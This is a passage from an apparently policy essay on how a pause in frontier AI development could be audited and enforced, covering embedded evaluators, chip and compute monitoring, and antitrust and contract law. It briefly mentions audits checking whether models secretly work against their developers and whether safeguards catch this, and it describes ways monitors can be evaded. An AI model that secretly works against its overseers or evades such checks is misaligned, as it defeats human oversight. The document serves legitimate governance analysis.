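An auditor who can only send prompts to a model learns little about whether its developer has stopped training the next one. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. To check a pause, testers need the model without its safeguards, and training records can show whether the developer trained it to pass a known test. Computing logs can reveal a training run that should have ended, and staff may know about a project that isn't in any log.

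Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 adds more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole organisation. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
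- Levels 3 and 4 require the auditor to take progressively less on trust. At level 4 it can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

A pause is hard to audit because the auditor must confirm that the paused work is not happening anywhere in the company. Level 2 on this scale may be enough if outsiders worry mainly about carelessness, but they need something close to level 4 if they suspect that a developer would secretly continue.

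### Embedded evaluators by December 2026

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace development. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September, and Altman called it a great idea and promised that OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

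Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove some kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). Three weeks later METR published a heavily redacted report on research acceleration, but this may not be a fair test of these terms because METR had begun that work in August.

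METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture again raises the problem of evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture's role is also hard to reconcile with a requirement described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic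 sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, that evaluators be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a specific task:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
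| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not agreed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Sees a handful of models; cannot publish results about internal-only ones |
| Goodfire | Studies models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

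Some of the terms protect the assessors' independence. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

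Critics make the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise".

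In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for a pause, because METR could examine every part of its assigned training run and still not know whether OpenAI had started another.

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said it covered OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither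 side had publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how restrictive the limits are. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Apollo Research can at least tell the public if evidence is missing. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. That right protects readers from false reassurance, but it doesn't let Apollo obtain the missing evidence. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies publish firm commitments.

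### Where are the chips?

Embedded evaluators depend on a company's cooperation. Rival companies or countries would also want evidence that does not rely on anyone's goodwill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives inspectors two tasks, which are to check that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and that no large undeclared uses exist. The paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a small experiment on a better algorithm would fall outside it.

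Developers would start by declaring their computing clusters. Governments could use existing technology to set up a registry of who owns each advanced chip, and could require owners to report sales and disposals. Inspectors could visit the declared sites, and satellite images and intelligence work could help them find undeclared ones.

Chips could also help verify their location. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a proposal in which a trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Current chips lack this feature, and many of those already in use could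 never receive it, so the checks would not cover all chips until those wear out.

A developer could try to avoid detection by splitting a training run among several small data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that better algorithms also keep reducing the size of cluster that would need monitoring. But splitting a run wastes computing power, so the developer would need more chips in total, and a registry covering most chips would make them harder to obtain.

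Bringing all advanced chips together in monitored facilities would simplify the search, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds this measure in only one of the eight plans it compares for controlling AI development. Four of the plans include devices outside the chips to verify what the chips are doing.

### Do the computing logs add up?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the work a developer declares with the work its chips could have done. Cloud companies already record much of the data needed for this as part of their own business. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip-hours, chip types, power use and network traffic among these records. But the chips' operator keeps the records and could falsify them.

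Baker and colleagues suggest independently estimating a developer's total computing work from power meters or other sensors. Even a small error in this estimate could hide a lot of work. If it could be wrong by 5%, a developer with 100,000 chips might use 5,000 of them in secret. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, a month of secret work would come to about 5 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole training of Kimi K2.5 is only slightly higher.

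Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work. The developer would save its model at regular intervals during training, and inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun them on a computing cluster both sides trust, and compare the results. If the developer had lied about 5% of the intervals, checking 60 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Researchers still need to build such clusters and learn to recognise code and data designed to fool the check.

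Network taps would record the data that chips exchange. Ben Harack and colleagues, whose work is associated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose "digital perimeters" around clusters. Inspectors would notice if the developer later changed its account of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for a gateway that captures this traffic for later checks without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. Network taps would not detect undeclared clusters, even if they worked perfectly.

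### Can inspectors tell training from ordinary use?

A pause on training would be much cheaper if customers could keep using existing models. Inspectors would then have to tell training from inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. This already works fairly well when operators cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

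Training is harder to detect when the operator disguises it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reviews two studies that trained classifiers on examples of AI training and other work. The classifiers reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but in some disguised cases they detected only 43% and 48–88% of training. One team restored detection to at least 98% by adding a second test that looked for each update to the model.

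Kimpson took another approach. He clamped a current sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, which meant sitting idle, reading prompts or generating text. A program learned what those recordings looked like and flagged any five-second period that looked different. It raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive periods. The method needs no examples of forbidden work, so an operator can't avoid detection with a new disguise unless it makes the hidden training look like permitted work.

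The monitor caught all 188 short episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run would use thousands of chips, so inspectors could look for simultaneous alarms on many chips.

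The initial recordings are a more serious weakness. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in a run that shared the chip with ordinary use. It still detected training that ran alone, so inspectors who tested it only that way would have thought it worked. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chip closely while making the initial recordings.

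The experiment also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor. The training included fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, in which a model may spend much of its time generating answers, as it does in ordinary use. This omission matters because post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning, can greatly increase dangerous abilities, as with GLM-5.3.

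A pause that restricts research also requires monitoring far more chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using classifiers to check whether AI models are helping with forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored nearly every relevant cluster.

### Is the deployed model the one that passed?

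A developer could submit a safe model for testing and deploy a different one. The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. The auditor calculates it during the test and compares it with the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers. If even one parameter has changed, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ.

Calculating a model's fingerprint is easy, but it is hard to prove that the server answering customers uses the model whose fingerprint it reports. Some AI chips already have security features that could help, but Baker and colleagues describe unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges in relying on them. Auditors could instead save a sample of real answers and try to reproduce them with the tested model on a trusted computer. Small differences in hardware and calculation can make the same model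 produce different answers, so auditors would have to control those differences first.

A developer can change how a system behaves without altering the model's parameters, by adding tools, changing its instructions or weakening its filters. Removing the cyber filters from Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, would give customers a more dangerous system with the same fingerprint. The auditor would therefore also have to check the software around the model. A company might also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if it makes no difference to safety.

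The developer could also serve the approved model to customers and keep using the failed one internally. Auditors would notice only if they could account for every model running on the company's chips. Transluce may examine an internal-only model at OpenAI, but its agreement prevents it from publishing the results, so the public would not learn of such a problem from its report.

### Inspections, and keeping secrets during them

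Inspectors can already interview staff and encourage whistleblowers to report hidden projects. Neither method requires new chips or sensors, and Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple and well precedented. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and whether those people lie convincingly. Limits like OpenAI's on informal conversations would weaken these methods, because the employee with the most useful information may not be on the approved list.

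If governments trust none of the monitoring, they could switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the hardware has no power. A shutdown would be much easier to check than a ban on training alone, but it would end the economic benefits of running existing models and do nothing about chips the inspectors had not found.

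Most other inspections would expose valuable secrets, including model parameters, training methods and customer data. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse material that the company won't show to people and summarise it for the auditors, who would then have to trust the system.

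Auditors also have secrets, especially their test questions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers described a confidential test of one of the company's models in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. They thought this protection would matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. MINT Research also describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute, so encryption does not always make tests slow.

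International inspections could use a small computing cluster that both sides had examined and physically secured. The cluster would process the developer's data and release only an agreed result, such as whether a sample of training records matched the declaration. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices could be used for theft or control. They want experts to vet the devices thoroughly, and several parties to approve any action by a device that can also enforce the rules. Inspectors could use the cluster only to answer questions they had thought of in advance. To find an undeclared project, they would still need to read internal messages and talk freely to staff.

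## Can companies lawfully agree to pause, and be held to it?

Even if inspectors could reliably verify a pause, developers' lawyers might advise against agreeing to one, because an agreement among rivals to stop work may break competition law in the United States and Europe. If it does, courts will probably refuse to enforce it, and a developer that ignored the pause might owe the others nothing.

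### Agreements to limit output in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, it condemns certain types of agreement without considering the companies' justifications. Price fixing, dividing up markets and limiting output usually fall under the per se rule.

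A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would promise each other not to develop or sell products they are racing to release. Two Supreme Court cases suggest how a court might treat it.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the body that runs American college sport had limited how many football games its members could televise. The Court wrote that it would ordinarily condemn such a limit without further inquiry. It applied the rule of reason only because rival teams must agree on some rules to offer a competition at all. The NCAA still lost, because the limits raised prices and the sport did not need them.

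AI developers would struggle to use the same argument, because they already sell models without agreeing to pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points to another passage in the case that may help them more. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to types of arrangement they have little experience with, and a pause triggered by a failed safety test would be new to them.

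*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is more discouraging. The society's code of ethics banned members from competing on price, and the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that its work was too dangerous for competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, expects courts to be just as unreceptive to AI developers, though he thinks the catastrophic risks might persuade some judges to be more charitable.

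The engineers' ban was permanent and covered every project, whether or not a particular bid was unsafe, whereas a conditional pause responds to a specific finding and ends when the developer deals with it. Developers could also argue that a pause improves what they sell, because customers want safe models and can't easily tell which ones are safe. A court could consider that as a benefit to competition under the rule of reason, but only if the companies first persuaded it not to apply the per se rule.

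### Article 101 in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a pause on training fits that description fairly well. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it had any effect on competition.

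European law is more flexible than the per se rule in one respect, because any agreement can in principle qualify for an exemption. The companies must show that their agreement meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- The companies still face competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

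A pause could fail several of these. Most of the people it protects from a pandemic or cyberattack would not be customers of the companies involved, and the Commission usually looks for benefits to consumers in the affected market. A pause that covers every frontier developer also leaves little competition to develop better models, though the companies would still compete on price and service.

Two Commission decisions show that it matters a lot whether companies agree to withdraw a worse product or hold back a better one. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. It reasoned that buyers would save on electricity and everyone would gain from less pollution. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond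 the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. A frontier model that fails a safety test is better in some ways and much worse in others, so neither decision settles whether companies could lawfully agree to withhold it.

Companies generally have to decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and those that get it wrong can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. American permission to pause would not protect them in Europe.

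### The legal risk of each kind of pause

Among Alaga and Schuett's three versions of pausing that no law requires, voluntary pausing carries the least legal risk. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company that stops work after reading about a rival's failed test has acted alone, even if every other company then does the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors cannot support a claim without facts that suggest they agreed on it.

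Companies can still get into legal trouble for what they say about a voluntary pause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, treats an invitation to collude as unlawful even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis had used a public call with analysts to tell its main rival how to end a price war. An AI company that publicly offers to pause if its rivals do is making a somewhat similar offer, although for a very different reason.

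A written agreement to pause carries much more risk. Felstead thinks a court could treat it as a plain agreement among competitors to limit output, which would bring it under the per se rule.

The mutual auditor is harder to classify, because each developer would contract only with the auditor. Alaga and Schuett thought that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the competition problem, but stressed that they were not antitrust experts. Felstead considers this version more defensible than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test would stop another's work.

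*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is a precedent for his concern. A cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight and asking them to restrict how rival cinemas showed their films. The Supreme Court inferred that the distributors had conspired with each other, because each knew the plan needed the others' cooperation. AI developers would likewise join a mutual auditor knowing their rivals had accepted the same terms, and most would not join otherwise.

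Felstead suggests that companies would have a better argument for the rule of reason if an independent auditor applied objective tests and had no discretion over the result. But Alaga and Schuett expect that whoever decides when work resumes will need discretion. Removing that discretion might make the scheme easier to defend in court but lead to worse judgments about whether a model is safe.

This is one example of a wider conflict that Felstead identifies, in which the features that make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would need.

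| Feature | Why the pause needs it | What a plaintiff could use it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Each developer expects the others to stop | The rivals reached an agreement |
| Duty to report failed tests | The others learn when to stop | How they coordinated |
| Verification | Nobody can secretly continue | Each company's restraint depended on the others' |
| Penalties | Breaking the promise is expensive | The promise was binding |

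A company's lawyers could reduce the risk by removing any of these features, but the pause would then be less likely to hold.

### The request for a waiver, and the lawsuit that followed

Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay, writing that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". A footnote quoted in *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

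Read literally, this would protect companies' talks about safety but not an agreement to stop. Other accounts describe a larger request. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. But Altman said publicly that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety.

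On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on public statements and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

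Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want damages and an order against joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training or release dates. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons.

The complaint's main weakness is that agreeing with an essay isn't an agreement to act. Altman said that pacing was necessary, but the public statements set no common limit on training and no start date. American law also allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition, so the request for a waiver can't itself be the violation. A statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, is more damaging to the companies. Stan writes that Lehane confirmed OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That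 work was probably lawful if it was about sharing test methods, but the plaintiffs have a much stronger case if it was about how fast to train new models.

Even a doubtful lawsuit can deter companies, because successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month pause made the service worth 5% less to them. Each subscriber would have lost $1 a month, for a total of $180 million, and the companies would owe $540 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies, which would have no right under federal law to make the others contribute.

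### Is the danger overstated?

Several current and former enforcers of American competition law doubt that AI companies need an exemption from it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, suggested that existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the largest companies would use the two to keep competitors out.

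Some critics agree with Ferguson. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The Los Angeles Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under a waiver. This fear is reasonable because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market, as aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*.

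But most of these officials meant safety cooperation in general, which is much easier to defend than a pause. Mondaq draws the line between sharing technical facts, such as a newly found weakness in a model, and coordinating release dates or the pace of development. Felstead agrees that joint testing and incident sharing would probably survive a legal challenge. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

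The disagreement is therefore fairly narrow. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a company could probably tell its rivals about a failed test without an antitrust exemption, provided it left out commercial secrets such as prices and launch plans. The legal risk comes from the rivals' binding promise to stop when they hear the news. Reassurance from federal officials does little to reduce that risk, because customers, competitors and state attorneys general can also sue.

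### Could the law make room for a pause?

Each of the possible solutions protects companies to a different degree.

| Route | Who must act | Could it cover an agreement to stop? | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Yes | None directly, though courts may find them persuasive |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, at a company's request | Yes, for the plan the company describes | None directly |
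| Cooperative research statute | Companies, by notifying both agencies | Probably not without an amendment | Actual instead of triple damages |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The president | Possibly, if the plan serves national defence | A legal defence |
| New safe harbour | Congress | Yes | Complete, if it also overrides state law |

**Guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC published joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had published nothing new by the summer, according to aicentral. In September Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law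 was enough or companies needed clearer guidance.

Restoring the old guidelines would not help much. Felstead explains that under those guidelines, the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful if the partners had no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. A pause works only if nearly every frontier developer joins, so it would fail both tests. New guidelines would have to state when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

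A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a **business review letter** saying whether the department would sue. The department may reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will, or that it declines to say. Even after a favourable answer, it can still bring a case later. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have avoided asking because they fear the department would decline to say, which would leave them more uncertain and alert the regulator.

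Woodward's offer of a meeting makes this route more attractive. The companies would need to draft a contract with a mutual auditor before they could ask, and the draft would be useful whatever the answer. This seems the quickest way to learn whether the legal obstacle is as serious as Felstead believes.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the agencies, any award against them is limited to actual damages, which would reduce the $540 million in the earlier example to $180 million. The Act covers experiments and the testing of models, so joint safety evaluations would probably qualify.

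The Act probably wouldn't cover a pause, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict how a partner markets or provides its products, as well as most restrictions on a partner's other research. Felstead proposes an amendment for pauses that respond to specific safety triggers and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Courts would still weigh each pause's benefits against its harms, so *Professional Engineers* could remain an obstacle unless Congress also told courts to count safety as a benefit.

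Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies for the national defence, and companies that follow the rules gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. Officials take part in the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive plan would achieve the purpose. These are good protections against ordinary collusion. The law also provides a defence against breach-of-contract claims, which would help a company that had promised customers a model it could no longer release.

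The obstacle is mainly political, because a president would have to decide that frontier AI threatened national defence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Donald Trump calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

The closest model for a new safe harbour is a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk", an idea Felstead supports. The draft would clearly protect a company that warned its rivals about a failed test. But "assistance" may not include an agreement to stop training, so a safe harbour for pausing would have to mention such agreements explicitly.

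*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill at an earlier stage of negotiations in 2026. No exemption had become law when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued in September.

A fairly narrow antitrust safe harbour could still allow a coordinated pause. It could apply only when an independent auditor reports a failed test, last for a fixed period such as 90 days unless a regulator extends it, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. It should also let smaller developers join on the same terms, which would answer part of Gomez's objection. If a law required the pause instead, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies obeying a legal duty would not be conspiring.

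### What if a developer breaks the agreement?

If the developers solved the antitrust problem and one of them kept training its model during a pause, the others could sue for breach of contract. A court normally awards damages that put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise, but a rival would find its loss hard to prove. The danger falls mostly on the public, which isn't a party to the contract.

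The developers could write a fixed penalty into their agreement, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, but it would have to be large enough to deter companies from continuing. If a developer expects to gain $2 billion from continuing and thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $4 billion. American courts may refuse to enforce so large a sum, because they accept an amount agreed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and is not meant to punish. English courts are more flexible and will enforce a severe clause if it is proportionate to a legitimate interest.

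A court order to stop would be more useful than damages. Alaga and Schuett warn that in many countries forcing a party to perform a contract is difficult or impossible. A pause may be easier to enforce than most promises, because courts are more willing to forbid an action than to supervise a complicated task. The developers seeking the order would still have to convince a judge that money could not repair the harm, and they would need the order within days. The contract could help by stating that a breach causes irreparable harm and by having the auditor check compliance, although neither clause would bind the judge.

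Arbitration would let the parties choose arbitrators who understand AI, which is why Alaga and Schuett propose an independent panel of experts to settle disputes. It also keeps trade secrets out of open court, and most countries will enforce a foreign arbitration award. But arbitrators cannot bind people who never signed the contract, such as the subscribers in *Buist*, and courts can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with competition law.

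Competition law would therefore threaten a pause even in a dispute between the developers themselves. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court let a company that was sued for money it had promised to pay argue in its defense that the promise broke antitrust law. Under Article 101, a prohibited agreement is void. A developer that wanted to escape a pause could argue that the whole contract was illegal, and stronger commitments in the contract might strengthen that argument.

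Expelling a member from an industry body would avoid going to court, at least at first. The Frontier Model Forum could expel a company that refused to pause, but the company would lose little beyond its reputation and access to shared safety information. If membership became valuable enough for expulsion to hurt, the expelled company might sue its competitors for joining forces to exclude it. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat an expulsion as automatically illegal, but indicated that it might do so if the group controlled something its members needed to compete.

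Protection that only the government can offer might be a stronger incentive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could opt into oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. In return, they could not be sued in tort over customers' misuse of their models. Although Ball did not design the scheme for pausing, the private body could make pausing a condition, and a developer that kept working would lose its protection. No one would need to calculate a rival's losses.

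### Who pays for a mistaken pause?

Even a careful auditor will sometimes stop harmless work. In the earlier example, about two-thirds of the pauses were unnecessary. If each pause cost the industry $1 billion, a single successful lawsuit could bankrupt an auditor.

The developer whose model failed could claim that the auditor broke its contract or tested the model carelessly. In the mutual auditor version, the other developers would also have contracts with the auditor, so they could make similar claims. If the auditor published a false result, it might also face a claim for damaging the developer's reputation. If a court decided that the scheme was a conspiracy, the auditor could be liable as one of its organisers.

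The threat of lawsuits could influence the auditor's decisions, even though a wrong result doesn't by itself prove negligence. A developer can easily show what a needless pause cost, but the victims of a missed danger may never learn that the auditor was involved. An auditor worried mainly about its own liability would therefore hesitate to start a pause.

Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they are seaworthy. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the owner of a certified ship that sank sought $264 million from the society, which had charged $85,000. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that the society could not have meant to accept so large a risk for so small a fee. An AI auditor could make the same argument if it were sued over a mistaken pause, but it would be safer to settle liability in the contract.

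The contract could make the auditor liable only for bad faith or gross negligence, and cap the damages it would have to pay. It should apply the same standard to starting a pause and to failing to start one, so the auditor has no financial reason to prefer either mistake. A common fund could compensate developers for some needless pauses, which might also make them more willing to join. These terms would not bind outsiders such as customers and investors, so Congress might have to extend the liability limits to their claims.

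### Broken public promises

A company that announces it will pause under certain conditions has no contract with the public, but it may have a legal duty not to mislead. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC could argue that customers chose a company partly because it had promised to stop when its models became dangerous.

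This approach largely avoids the problem of agreements among competitors, because each company makes its own promise. Deception would be easiest to prove if the promise were specific, such as a commitment to stop training whenever a named test gives a certain result. But companies often make looser commitments. Anthropic wrote in June only that it "expected" to slow down or pause if others verifiably did so. A company can also usually change its policy before the conditions for pausing arise.

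The FTC's remedies are also slow. For a first offence, it usually negotiates an order that forbids further deception, and it can seek large fines if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking privacy commitments in a 2012 order. By the time the FTC had completed both steps, a model that should have been paused would probably be obsolete.

In 2023, the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Alaga and Schuett cite this investigation and suggest that regulators could try to enforce a pause with existing powers of this kind. If the FTC brought a case over a broken promise to pause, it would have to decide how literally to read companies' safety commitments. Reading them strictly would make existing promises more credible, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less.

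## Could a government order a pause?

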